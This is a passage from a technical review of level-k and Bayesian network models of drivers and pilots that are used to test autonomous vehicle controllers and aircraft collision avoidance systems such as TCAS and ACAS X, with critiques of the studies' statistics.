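The wider view lets a driver notice a car two lanes away that is heading for the same gap. Albaba and Yildiz found fewer crashes than earlier level-k studies and attribute this to removing such blind spots. They also call their crash rates realistic, citing an American average of 2 crashes per million miles, but their tests are far too short to show this. They ran 100 simulations of 100 seconds for each of 33 combinations of level and traffic density, which comes to about 5,000 miles even at the top speed of 55 miles per hour. If no crash had occurred over that distance, they could only have concluded with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 600 per million miles.

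Albaba and Yildiz also trained a third level and combined level-k reasoning with noise by having drivers choose by the logit rule, with λ rising from 0.02 to 1 during training. Such a driver can wrongly predict what other cars will do and can also choose badly given its predictions.

### Level-k drivers at intersections

In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Tian, Li and colleagues applied level-k driver models to intersections without traffic lights. Intersections involve too many possible situations for the reinforcement learning that Li and colleagues had used on highways, so each driver plans ahead instead. Every quarter of a second, the driver predicts the other cars' movements by assuming their drivers are one level lower, compares all 1,296 sequences of four actions, and carries out the first action of the best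 one. A neural network learns to copy these decisions so that the simulation runs quickly, and it agreed with the full calculation in 97.8% of test cases.

The level-0 driver in this model treats every other car as a stationary obstacle, in effect expecting everyone else to give way. Level-1 drivers are therefore cautious and level-2 drivers aggressive, as at the narrow gap. In one example at a T-junction, three level-1 cars got stuck because each yielded to the others, and with three level-2 cars there was a collision. In 2,000 random trials of each combination, the success rate was lowest for level-2 drivers among other level-2 drivers.

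Tian and colleagues used this traffic to tune a simple controller that yields to any car on a conflicting path within a set distance. When all the other cars were level 1, a distance of 6 to 7.5 metres worked well because they gave way to the automated car. The same setting caused many collisions when some or all of the other cars were level 2. Distances of 11.5 to 13 metres worked well in every mix of traffic. An engineer who tested only against level-1 drivers could have chosen a dangerous setting.

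They also tested a more sophisticated controller, which estimates each nearby driver's level from its actions. It starts by assigning a 50% probability to each of levels 1 and 2. If the first informative action fits level 2, the probability of level 2 rises to about 62%, and further evidence raises it again. This controller did better than the simple one, but the test favoured it because the level-1 and level-2 models it uses to predict other cars are the same ones that drive them in the simulation. Its predictions are almost perfect once it has identified a simulated driver's level, but real drivers won't match its models so closely.

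### Beliefs and styles in a mixed population

A level-2 driver in these models expects everyone else to be exactly level 1. In 2004, the economists Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed a less rigid alternative, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, in which each person expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of people at level k is

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of reasoning steps, about 1.5 in their experiments. At that value, 22% of people are level 0, 33% are level 1 and 25% are level 2. A level-2 driver knows the relative sizes of the two lower groups, and so expects 40% of other drivers to be level 0 and 60% to be level 1.

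At the narrow gap, this belief reverses what a level-2 driver does. If level-0 drivers always go and level-1 drivers yield, the level-2 driver expects the other car to go with a probability of 40%. Going is then worth 2 − 12 × 0.4 = −2.8, so the level-2 driver yields. All higher levels also yield, because they expect more than one car in six to go. Only the level-0 drivers go, and both cars go in 5% of encounters. If each driver instead expects everyone to be exactly one level lower, all the even levels go, and both cars go in 28% of encounters. The population and payoffs are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what drivers believe about one another.

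Two or three levels also give a simulation very few kinds of driver. *Driver modeling using a continuous policy space* (Yaldiz and Yıldız, 2023) extends level-k reasoning to a continuous range of policies, using Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions to data. A driver can then fall between the standard levels, which should help the model fit individuals who match none of them.

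Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) added variety in *CHARMS* by giving drivers different goals. They used reinforcement learning to train one level-1 driver and eight kinds of level-2 driver for a three-lane highway. Each level-2 driver leans towards either safety or efficiency, and its attitude to others is competitive, egoistic, prosocial or altruistic. The attitude determines how much the driver's reward depends on whether the cars behind can speed up or have to slow down. The researchers then trained the drivers further on recordings from German highways, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policies. The penalty is meant to keep the styles distinct while the driving becomes more human.

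CHARMS takes the Poisson distribution from cognitive hierarchy theory but uses it instead to set the mix of social attitudes among its drivers. A binomial distribution sets the balance between safety and efficiency. A tester can therefore control the traffic with two numbers, but neither describes how far ahead people think. All the finished drivers are level 2, and each was trained to expect only level-1 traffic.

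In 1,800 runs of 20 seconds among cars that follow a standard rule-based model, the CHARMS driver crashed in 0.4% of runs (about 7), compared with 2.3% (about 41) for an earlier level-k driver. The gap is too large to be due to chance. However, the earlier driver wasn't trained on recordings, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from the new rewards or from the human data. The traffic that CHARMS generates also resembled the German recordings more closely than traffic from competing models did, but this is less impressive because the CHARMS drivers were trained on the same dataset. The smoothness figures are inconsistent. One table gives a harsh-acceleration rate of 0.7% for the efficient, egoistic driver, and another gives 18.6% for the same style in the same kind of traffic.

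### How much depends on the assumptions

The level-0 rule determines how drivers at every higher level behave. If level-0 drivers at the narrow gap always yield instead of always going, level-1 drivers go and level-2 drivers yield, so every driver's behaviour reverses. With the mix of 10% level 0, 60% level 1 and 30% level 2, the share of encounters in which both cars go rises from 16% to 36%.

The published models define level 0 differently. It is a cautious driver on Li and colleagues' highway and an aggressive one at Tian and colleagues' intersections, so "level 1" does not describe the same kind of driver in both models. This makes it hard to justify borrowing the share of drivers at each level from other research, as Li and colleagues did. Their shares come from an analysis of laboratory coordination games, which had a different level 0 and did not involve driving. Tian and colleagues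 instead made level 1 and level 2 equally common in their mixed traffic. Neither study measured the shares among real drivers on the road.

A trained driver can also do badly outside the traffic it trained in. Albaba and Yildiz point out that a level-k driver may not respond well to any level except the one just below. Li tested this by putting each level into the same mixed traffic. Level-1 drivers had the most violations, because they had learned to drive among cars that never change lanes. Level-2 drivers had fewer, and the cautious level-0 drivers had the fewest, even though they reason the least.

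Defenders can answer that such mistakes are the reason to use the method. Li and colleagues note that many real accidents happen because a driver misjudges what nearby vehicles will do. Tian and colleagues similarly argue for keeping collisions between level-2 drivers in the simulation. These drivers are aggressive but have a reason for each action, so they may provide a more realistic test than cars that act at random or deliberately do the worst possible thing. This is a good argument for using level-k traffic to find weaknesses, but it doesn't justify the frequency of the mistakes, which depends on the level-0 rule and the mix of driver levels.

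Testers can reduce this dependence by repeating the test with several level-0 rules and mixes. If one controller is safer than another in all of them, the ranking is fairly robust even though nobody knows the true mix. The yielding distance of 11.5 to 13 metres passed a limited version of this check, with three populations but only one level-0 rule. Researchers could also estimate the mix from recorded traffic by finding which level best predicts each driver's actions. But this method assigns every driver to one of the available levels, so it produces percentages even if the level-0 rule is wrong and the levels don't match real drivers. The estimate is worth using only if the levels also predict what the drivers do next.

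### Choosing between level-k and equilibrium models

The main practical advantage of level-k reasoning is that it scales to many cars. During training, only one driver learns at a time, because all the others already have fixed policies. After training, each driver only looks up an action or runs a small network. Li's simulator runs 200 seconds of traffic with up to 30 cars in less than half a second. By contrast, the left-turn model that Lian and colleagues fitted covers two cars, and they leave larger scenes to future work. Pham and colleagues handle several cars with an equilibrium model but describe the calculation as challenging.

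Level-k reasoning also avoids having to choose among several equilibria. The level-0 rule determines who goes first at the narrow gap, whereas quantal response equilibrium can give three possible answers. The tester still has to assume a level-0 rule, but states it explicitly, so others can inspect and change it.

The best model for a test depends mainly on how well the drivers know the situation. Most laboratory games are new to their players, while drivers may have merged at the same junction hundreds of times and learned how often others give way. A quantal response equilibrium is the better starting point for a familiar encounter between two cars, provided there are enough recordings to estimate the noise in drivers' choices. Level-k reasoning is more plausible where drivers have had little chance to correct their expectations, such as at an unfamiliar junction or when they first meet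 an automated car that does not behave like a person. It is also more practical when the test needs dozens of interacting cars.

Where a traffic rule decides who goes first, neither model may be the best choice. Li used level-k reasoning for highways, where driving style matters most, but built a separate model for intersections. In that model, the car with the right of way leads and the other follows. It produced no collisions or deadlocks in random trials with four cars at four-way intersections. Testers who also need drivers who ignore the right of way have to add them separately.

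## Predicting whether pilots will follow a collision alert

A simulated airline pilot, unlike a simulated driver, has to respond to the system under test as well as to the traffic. The designers of TCAS assumed a standard pilot who follows every resolution advisory promptly and exactly. Radar recordings show how far real pilots depart from this assumption, and researchers have used the recordings to predict which advisories pilots will follow.

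### What the radar recordings show

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports that a radar station in the Boston area picked up 1,725 advisories in about 200,000 flight hours from June 2005 to January 2006, or one every 116 hours. When the advisory was to climb, only 13% of pilots responded as the designers had assumed, by starting within five seconds and reaching 1,500 feet per minute. Another 63% moved in the right direction but started too late or climbed too gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction.

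Other studies count compliance differently. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) cites an American radar study in which pilots complied with 41% of climb advisories and 59% of descend advisories. It also cites a European study in which they complied with 59% of climb and descend advisories combined.

A much larger study by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, covers nine million flight hours. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) concludes from it that pilots often fly advisories incorrectly. Their shorter article, *What's Going On Up There?*, reports that pilots followed 38% of advisories and ignored or opposed 58%. The international federation of air traffic controllers, IFATCA, puts the share of opposite manoeuvres in that study at 34%. Compliance was markedly better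 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

A modeller who uses one of these percentages must also use its definition of compliance. In Boston, 13% of pilots complied by the strictest definition, but 76% at least moved in the right direction. Data recorded on board the aircraft could help, because they show the delay and strength of each response more precisely than radar does. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add compliance indicators based on such data to its safety dashboard in 2025.

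### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tu-154 airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying towards each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS. Forty-three seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before the controller had finished speaking, TCAS advised the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided above the town of Überlingen about 35 seconds after the advisories, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

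TCAS can reverse an advisory if the danger continues. A reversal would have told the Russian crew to descend, as they were already doing, and the DHL crew to climb. According to Kuchar and Drumm, no reversal came because only one of two coordinating TCAS units can start one, and here it was the Russian unit. Its software predicted the aircraft's path on the assumption that the crew was climbing as advised, so the predicted separation looked adequate until the last few seconds. If the DHL unit had been the one able to start a reversal, a different rule would have blocked it, because the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude throughout.

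The assumption about the pilot was therefore built into the safety system as well as the tests. European researchers proposed that TCAS check whether the aircraft is moving as advised, and that the 100-foot rule be removed. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated these changes in encounters where one of the two crews disregards its advisory. In the encounters where the changes made a difference, they increased vertical separation in 92%, prevented a near mid-air collision in 22% and caused one in 2%. Version 7.1 of TCAS includes the changes.

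The usual measure of a collision avoidance system is its risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In Lincoln Laboratory's simulations of European airspace, the risk ratio was about 0.02 when both crews responded properly and 0.23, more than ten times as high, when one crew did not respond.

### Why ignoring an alert can be reasonable

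Most advisories concern aircraft that would have passed each other safely. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of American radar data in which 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude, and 12% came during approaches to parallel runways. In clear weather, controllers may let pilots judge by eye a safe distance from an aircraft landing on the next runway. TCAS has no information about this arrangement. If it advises a climb, the pilot has to abandon the landing to avoid an aircraft that may be in plain view.

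Under American rules, crews are expected to follow advisories, but may decline if following one would endanger the flight, or if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can stay clear of it. Other authorities are stricter. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025), pilots must obey every advisory at once, even if it contradicts air traffic control.

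A good argument for the stricter rule is that a pilot who looks out of the window can see where the other aircraft is but not what its crew is about to do. In April 2005, near Boston, a crew followed an advisory to descend just as the pilot of an aircraft without TCAS also began to descend, presumably to avoid the first aircraft after seeing it. The two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and about 0.3 nautical miles (1,800 feet) horizontally. If both aircraft have TCAS, a pilot who moves against an advisory also defeats the coordination between the two units, as happened at Überlingen.

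Pilots have reasons for ignoring alerts, and these reasons are more common in some situations than in others. A model that uses a single compliance rate for all encounters leaves out this variation.

### Learning the pattern from 80,955 encounters

Londner and Moss aimed to predict the pilot's response in each encounter from the circumstances of the encounter. Their data came from 21 radars, mostly near large American airports, that record the advisories aircraft transmit. They selected encounters from 2008 to 2016 in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. They excluded military and formation flights, very short encounters and any in which TCAS later reversed the advisory, which left 80,955 encounters.

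These radars measure an aircraft's position only about every 4.6 seconds, and its altitude in steps of 25 or 100 feet. That is too coarse to show exactly when a pilot reacted or how hard the aircraft accelerated. Londner and Moss therefore classified pilots only as responding or not, and counted a response if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds. The advised rate is 1,500 feet per minute.

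They then built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows connect variables that are statistically related. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The network had 14 nodes, including the type of aircraft, the airspace, the distance between the aircraft, the pilot's response and the final miss distance.

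A program learned the arrows from the data. Londner and Moss first sorted the nodes into four layers by time: the situation before the alert, the advisory, the response and the outcome. Arrows could not point backwards in time, so the program could not use the miss distance to explain the response that came before it. The program repeatedly added the arrow that most improved the fit, then removed those not worth keeping. From six candidate networks, the researchers chose one with at most five parents per node. A version that allowed eight fitted slightly better but was more complicated.

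In the chosen network, the pilot's response depends directly on five factors. The two strongest are whether the advisory opposes the aircraft's current climb or descent and whether the aircraft is approaching one of two parallel runways. The others are whether the advisory is to climb or descend, the horizontal distance to the other aircraft, and the aircraft's vertical speed. Once these five are known, the other information available before the response does not improve the model's prediction.

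| Encounters | Share of the data | Pilots who responded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 56% |
| Climb advisory | 63.5% | 44% |
| Descend advisory | 36.5% | 77% |
| Advisory opposes the current climb or descent | 35.2% | 29% |
| The same, away from parallel approaches | 19.5% | 47% |
| The same, on a parallel approach | 15.7% | 7% |

The 7% fits the case of a pilot about to land who can see the neighbouring aircraft and gets an advisory to climb. But parallel approaches don't make pilots less responsive in general. The published rates imply that when the advisory did not oppose the aircraft's current movement, about 82% of pilots on parallel approaches responded, compared with about 68% elsewhere.

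The definition of a response probably explains much of the gap between advisories that oppose the aircraft's current movement and those that don't. An aircraft already descending towards the runway at 700 feet per minute counts as responding to a descend advisory even if the pilot does nothing. If the advisory is to climb and the pilot only levels off, the aircraft counts as not responding, although levelling off may be enough to avoid a collision. Londner and Moss suspect a similar effect in the link between vertical speed and response.

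The rates may also not apply to airline pilots, because major airlines account for only 8% of the aircraft in the data, while helicopters make up 36% and business jets 26%. Anyone simulating airliners should check the rates against airline data first.

### How an average hides the risk

To find out how much the pilot model matters, Londner and Moss tested TCAS on 3,976,080 simulated encounters. These came from an encounter model, a statistical model built from radar data that generates realistic situations in which aircraft come close. Each encounter had a weight that reflected how likely it is in American airspace. Pilots who responded did so in the standard way, so the four pilot models differed only in how often pilots responded:

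| Pilot model | Response when the first instruction is to climb or descend | Response to other advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect compliance | 100% | 100% |
| One rate for everything | 86% | 86% |
| Average rate for climb and descend | 66% | 100% |
| Rate for each encounter | Calculated from the network | 100% |

The estimated risk ratio rose with each successive model in the table, both when two TCAS aircraft met and when only one had TCAS. The first increase is unsurprising because pilots in the second model respond less often. The third and fourth models have the same average response rate for climb and descend advisories, but the fourth uses lower rates for some encounters and higher rates for others. Risk was higher with the fourth model because pilots were least likely to respond in the encounters that were most dangerous without TCAS.

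An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are two classes of encounter, and a pilot's response removes 95% of the risk of a near mid-air collision.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 90% | 10% |
| Risk without the system | 0.1% | 2% |
| Pilots who respond | 80% | 30% |

On average, 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of pilots respond. If the tester uses that rate for every encounter, the risk ratio is 1 − 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.29. Without the system, 100,000 encounters would produce 90 near mid-air collisions in class A and 200 in class B. With the system, using each class's own response rate, about 22 would remain in class A and 143 in class B. The true risk ratio is 165/290, or 0.57, which is twice the first estimate.

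In general, if class i has a share wᵢ of the encounters, a risk rᵢ without the system and a response rate pᵢ, and a response removes a fraction e of the risk, then

risk ratio = 1 − e × (Σ wᵢrᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢrᵢ).

The fraction in brackets is an average response rate that gives dangerous encounters more weight. In the example it is 46%, well below the ordinary average of 75%. Using the ordinary average can also overstate the risk ratio. If the two response rates are swapped, so that pilots respond more often in the dangerous class, the ordinary average gives a risk ratio of 0.67 when the true value is 0.39.

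One of Londner and Moss's figures looks wrong. They give an overall response rate of 86%, but if the network applied to about 20% of the weighted encounters, as they say, the rate should be about 93%. Using 93% would lower the second model's risk and enlarge the increase from the second model to the third, so the correction would not weaken their conclusion.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the response rates apply to real emergencies. The radar recordings are mostly of safe encounters, while the simulated encounters are dangerous by design. A pilot who ignored an alert because the other aircraft was clearly going to miss might have obeyed it on a true collision course. The network includes the distance between the aircraft but not whether the pilot could see the other one, so it may predict too little compliance in real emergencies. In other ways, the model makes TCAS look safer than it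 is, because simulated pilots who respond always do so perfectly and there is no category for pilots who move the opposite way. The test is therefore strong evidence that averaging can distort the result, but weaker evidence about the actual risk.

Better estimates of how often pilots comply could also change which advisory a system gives. Suppose that descending would remove 95% of the risk but only 40% of pilots would do it, while climbing would remove 85% and 80% would do it. A system that assumes perfect compliance would advise a descent, which would remove 38% of the risk on average, even though advising a climb would remove 68%.

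### Designing ACAS X for unreliable pilots

TCAS chooses its advisories with a long list of hand-written rules. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), even small changes to these rules can affect safety and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. TCAS's successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), instead chooses advisories by optimisation, weighing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts.

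Research that preceded ACAS X showed how to include an unreliable pilot in this kind of optimisation. In the version that Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2011) describe in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, a near mid-air collision costs 1, a new alert or a reversal costs 0.01, and a stronger advisory costs 0.009. The expected cost of action a in situation s, with k seconds left before the aircraft meet horizontally, is

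Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min Jₖ₋₁(s′, a′).

Here C is the immediate cost, T is the probability that the next situation will be s′, the sum runs over all next situations, and "min" selects the lowest-cost action a′ in each. The program starts at the moment the aircraft meet and works backwards. During a flight, the system looks up the costs and chooses the action with the lowest cost. In one example, a descend advisory had an expected cost of 0.044, no advisory 0.046 and a climb advisory 0.055, so the system advised the pilot to descend.

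The pilot's behaviour affects the calculation through T. After a first advisory, the simulated pilot has a one-in-six chance of responding in each second. The average delay is five seconds, as for the standard pilot, but a third of pilots take longer and 13% take more than ten seconds. If the advisory changes, the chance of following the new one is one in four. In a simpler version of the model, a pilot who misses the change stops responding. In a more detailed version, a pilot who was following the old advisory may keep following it.

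The system cannot directly observe whether the pilot has decided to respond, so it estimates the probability and updates it every second from the aircraft's vertical speed. At Überlingen, the Russian aircraft's descent would have been strong evidence that its crew was not following the advisory to climb.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested the approach on half a million encounters with aircraft that had no collision avoidance system. The table gives near mid-air collisions per million encounters, with the simpler pilot model in the right-hand column.

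| Alerting logic | Pilots respond after a fixed delay | Pilots respond unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 113 | 269 |
| Optimised for a fixed delay | 58 | 140 |
| Optimised for unpredictable pilots | 59 | 72 |

The logic designed for a fixed delay had 142% more near mid-air collisions when pilots were unpredictable. Logic designed for unpredictable pilots avoided most of that increase and performed almost as well when pilots were punctual. Both optimised versions issued alerts in 12% to 13% of encounters, compared with 47.5% for TCAS. However, the comparison favours the new logic because the sensors in the test were free of noise and the unpredictable pilots followed exactly the model used in the optimisation.

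These simulated pilots are often late but seldom fail to respond. Only 5% have not reacted within 15 seconds of the first advisory, while 44% of the pilots in Londner and Moss's recordings did not meet their test in that time. Lowering the one-in-six chance of responding may not solve this, because a system that expects slower pilots may have to alert earlier, which could produce more unnecessary alerts and give pilots more reason to ignore them. A fixed response probability can't represent this feedback. The feedback also means the lower alert rate might itself improve compliance, a benefit that the test leaves out.

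### Modelling remote pilots

A remote pilot of an unmanned aircraft cannot look out of the window, and commands take time to reach the aircraft. If the aircraft carries TCAS, the simplest model of the pilot is still a delay before the advised manoeuvre. Kuchar and Drumm report simulations of the Global Hawk, a large American military drone, in which the risk of a near mid-air collision rose sharply once the delay exceeded 10 to 15 seconds, especially at low altitude. With a long enough delay, the risk was higher with TCAS than without it. One reason is that if TCAS reverses its advice, a late response can move the aircraft in the wrong direction.

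Newer "detect and avoid" systems leave more of the decision to the pilot. A display shows nearby traffic and marks the headings and altitudes that would keep the aircraft "well clear", a much wider margin than the one that defines a near mid-air collision. The pilot chooses when to manoeuvre, in which direction and how far, so a model has to represent all three choices. *A Model of Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Detect and Avoid Maneuver Decisions* (Guendel, Kuffner and Maki, 2017) presents such a model, built from experiments in which pilots flew simulated encounters.

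The model first determines how long the pilot takes to respond. The simulated pilot takes an average of 5 seconds to notice the alert and form a plan, 11 seconds to get approval from air traffic control and 3 seconds to enter the command. Each delay varies at random. For the most urgent kind of alert, the pilot skips the call to air traffic control, which cuts the average total from 19 seconds to 8.

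The model then chooses a direction, starting from the smallest left turn, right turn, climb and descent that the display suggests. If the suggested left and right turns are equally safe, the pilot picks the smaller one 80% of the time, or always if they differ by more than 40 degrees. The same 80% rule applies to climbing and descending. The pilot then chooses between the preferred turn and the preferred vertical manoeuvre. If the two are equally safe, the chance of turning is between 40% and 65%, depending on how well the aircraft turns and climbs. Finally, the pilot usually adds a margin to the suggested manoeuvre. For a turn in the easier direction, this margin averages 30 degrees.

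Guendel and colleagues took most of these numbers from an experiment in which 27 drone pilots each flew 18 encounters. The pilots failed to stay well clear 38 times, and the model predicted about 34. The match is close, but the researchers used the same experiment to build the model. Some of the model's errors also partly cancel out in the total. In two encounters where the other aircraft turned towards the drone, the pilots did worse than the model predicted, and in another they did better.

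The researchers then ran the model through a million encounters with perfect sensors and obtained a risk ratio of 0.039. The simulated pilots' manoeuvres caused about 44% of the remaining near mid-air collisions. The low risk ratio also depends on a cooperative pilot, who may respond slowly or choose a poor direction but never deliberately ignores an alert that persists. The pilots in the experiments knew their task was to avoid traffic, and might behave differently after months of routine flights and unnecessary alerts.

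The averaging error also affects the model's delays. In an earlier experiment, pilots took an average of 8.6 seconds to start responding when the other aircraft was climbing or descending, and 4.4 seconds when it was level. But the model draws the initial delay from the same distribution in both cases. If climbing and descending aircraft are also more dangerous, the model will underestimate the risk even though its average delay is about right.

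## Simulating pilots who weigh an alert against what they see

Response rates from radar recordings show how often pilots followed an existing system's advisories, but not why, so they can't be used to predict what pilots would do if the alerts, the cockpit display or the traffic changed. Lee and Wolpert modelled how pilots decide. In interviews, pilots told them that they may stay on course if a collision looks unlikely, but tend to follow the advisory when they are unsure.

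### A network with people in it

Lee and Wolpert's framework, the semi network-form game, starts from a Bayesian network like the one that Londner and Moss learned from radar data. Machines and physics are "chance nodes", each with fixed probabilities given the values of its parents. People are "decision nodes", which have a utility function instead of fixed probabilities. The program calculates how likely each action is from the person's utility function and what the person can observe, which is limited to the node's parents. Formally, the game consists of the nodes and arrows, the values each node can take, a utility function for each person, a list of who controls which node, and the fixed probabilities of the chance nodes. "Semi" refers to the restriction that each person controls only one node.

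For two aircraft, the network works like this:

1. The world state contains the position, heading and speed of both aircraft, the pilots' current commands and any messages between the two TCAS units.
2. Each TCAS unit measures this state with random errors, typically 100 feet in distance and 10 feet in altitude. Each pilot also observes it imperfectly, with typical errors of 100 feet along each horizontal direction and 20 feet in altitude.
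3. A simplified TCAS turns its measurements into an advisory to climb, descend or level off, or into no advisory.
4. The pilot considers the advisory and the observation, and chooses a vertical speed between 50 feet per second down and 50 feet per second up.
5. The program moves both aircraft forward, and the outcome becomes the next world state.

Each pilot chooses a manoeuvre only once, on receiving the first advisory. The aircraft always begins the manoeuvre five seconds later, so the model does not represent differences in how quickly pilots respond. It then keeps to the manoeuvre until the two aircraft have passed each other or come close enough to count as a near mid-air collision.

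### What the simulated pilot wants

Lee and Wolpert based the pilot's utility on the interviews:

u = α₁ log(δ + d_min) − α₂|ż − a| − α₃|T − a|.

The first term represents the pilot's wish to avoid a collision. d_min is the closest distance between the aircraft during the encounter, and δ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite if they collide. Because of the logarithm, a drop from 200 feet to 100 matters as much as a drop from 2,000 to 1,000. The second term penalizes leaving the current path, where ż is the aircraft's present vertical speed and a is the one the pilot chooses. The third penalizes departing from the advised vertical speed, T. The weight α₁ is the largest and α₃ the smallest. Only their ratios matter, because the pilot picks the option with the highest score.

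Suppose a pilot flying level gets an advisory to climb at 25 feet per second, and the weights (invented here) are 20 for the logarithm of the closest distance to the other aircraft, 1 for leaving the path and 0.5 for disregarding the advisory. Climbing loses 25 points for leaving the path, while staying level loses 12.5 for disregarding the advisory. Of these two options, the pilot prefers to climb only if that increases the closest distance by at least 87%, since 20 × ln 1.87 ≈ 12.5. If the other aircraft would pass 100 feet below, a climb of 336 feet more than quadruples the distance, so the pilot obeys. If it would pass 3,000 feet to the side at the same altitude, the same climb adds less than 1%, so the pilot ignores the advisory.

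With α₂ larger than α₃, the pilot never obeys just because TCAS has spoken. If a manoeuvre doesn't affect the distance, staying on course always scores higher. This fits poorly with the pilots who said that they follow the advisory when in doubt.

The simulated pilot also treats the advisory as evidence, considering only situations in which TCAS would have issued it. If TCAS often alerts needlessly, an advisory is weak evidence of danger. The framework can therefore represent pilots who discount such a system's alerts.

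### Choosing from a few imagined outcomes

An exact choice would require the expected utility of every possible vertical speed, averaged over everything the pilot doesn't know. Lee and Wolpert assume that people behave as if they approximate this with a few samples. Their "level-K relaxed strategy" combines level-k reasoning with satisficing:

1. The pilot draws M candidate moves at random. In this model, all vertical speeds are equally likely.
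2. For each candidate, the pilot imagines M′ outcomes. Each outcome includes a guess at the true positions and at the other pilot's alert and response, assuming that the other pilot reasons one level lower.
3. The pilot averages the utility over these outcomes.
4. The pilot flies the candidate with the highest average.

A level-0 pilot draws a vertical speed from a bell curve centred on the advisory, with a standard deviation of 20 feet per second. If the advisory is to climb at 25 feet per second, this pilot descends about 11% of the time. Lee and Wolpert's version for aircraft evaluates every candidate move against the same imagined situations, because otherwise a worse move could be chosen after being tested against easier ones.

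With M = 1, the pilot acts at random. As M and M′ grow, the pilot's choice approaches the true best response to a pilot one level lower. Lee and Wolpert set K = 2, M = 5 and M′ = 10, so every pilot is level 2 and wrongly expects the other to be level 1. In a shorter paper, *Game Theoretic Modeling of Human Behavior in Mid-Air Encounters*, they describe the parameters as the modellers' best judgement.

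Suppose that every climb is safe and every descent ends in a collision. The pilot still descends if all five candidates happen to be descents, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%. This probability would be the same if a descent merely wasted fuel, whereas under the logit rule a mistake becomes rarer as its consequences get worse. Raising the number of candidates, M, from 5 to 6 halves the probability, and raising it to 10 reduces the probability to 0.1%. An accident rate from this model would therefore depend heavily on M, which nobody has measured.

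The choice of M′ affects how simulated pilots treat small risks. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the other aircraft will turn into the pilot's path. If the pilot imagines ten outcomes, there is a 60% chance that none will include the turn, and the pilot will overlook the risk. Otherwise, at least one will include it, and if all outcomes count equally, the pilot will treat the risk as 10% or more.

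Because the candidates are random, a simulated pilot also can't carry on exactly as before. For a level aircraft, the candidate closest to level flight, out of five, is on average a climb or descent of 8.3 feet per second. Over 15 seconds, that changes the altitude by 125 feet, which is more than the vertical limit for a near mid-air collision. Pilots who see no danger and do nothing were a main reason for building the model, but it can't represent them properly. Adding "stay on course" and "obey exactly" to the candidates would fix this.

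A computing shortcut causes another problem. Few randomly imagined situations would have produced the advisory that the pilot received, so the program draws situations from close to the true one and uses weights to correct the average. The typical horizontal error in these samples is 5 feet, compared with 100 feet in the pilot's own observation. The weights would correct for this with enough samples, but ten samples so close to the truth can't represent a pilot who is 100 feet wrong about where the other aircraft is.

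### Testing changes to the alert system

Lee and Wolpert varied the model's settings and measured the closest distance between the aircraft, averaged over 1,800 encounters for each setting. Errors in the pilots' observations reduced this distance more than errors in the TCAS sensors did. Lee and Wolpert suggest that such results could help funders choose between better sensors and better cockpit displays.

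This finding depends on generous assumptions about what pilots can see. The simulated pilots always notice the other aircraft, even when it is behind them, and their observations don't get worse with distance. Their eyesight is almost as accurate as TCAS, so it makes sense for them to rely on what they see. The shortcut with the imagined situations makes the effect of observation errors even harder to interpret.

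As expected, the average distance also increased when TCAS used larger safety margins, when pilots gave more weight to avoiding a collision or less to staying on course, and when M and M′ were larger. However, this measure does not count unnecessary alerts, the main drawback of larger margins. An average distance is also a poor guide to near mid-air collisions, which make up only the extreme low end of the distribution.

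Lee and Wolpert discarded all encounters in which TCAS revised its first advisory, because a contradictory second instruction may confuse pilots and would need a separate model. TCAS may revise an advisory because a pilot has not responded as expected, so this choice probably removed some of the most dangerous encounters. It also means the model can't be used to test the changes made after Überlingen to how TCAS reverses its advisories.

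The most ambitious experiment added horizontal advisories, which TCAS doesn't give. Lee and Wolpert assumed that better tracking would supply the missing heading information. The first aircraft to get an advisory was always told to keep its heading. The program then simulated the rest of the encounter with each of five instructions for the second aircraft, from hard left to hard right, and issued the one that gave the largest average separation. This system kept the aircraft further apart than one that told both pilots to keep their headings, and the improvement extended across the whole distribution of distances. Some gain was almost certain, because the program chose each instruction using the same pilot model that then responded to it.

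### From one decision to a whole flight

Modelling one decision per pilot may be enough for a short encounter, but pilots in busy airspace keep adjusting their course. Giving each decision its own node soon becomes impractical, because the computing time grows roughly as N^K for N decisions at level K. At level 2, simulating two pilots who make one decision each takes about 2² = 4 rounds of sampling, while simulating 50 pilots who make 20 decisions each takes about a million.

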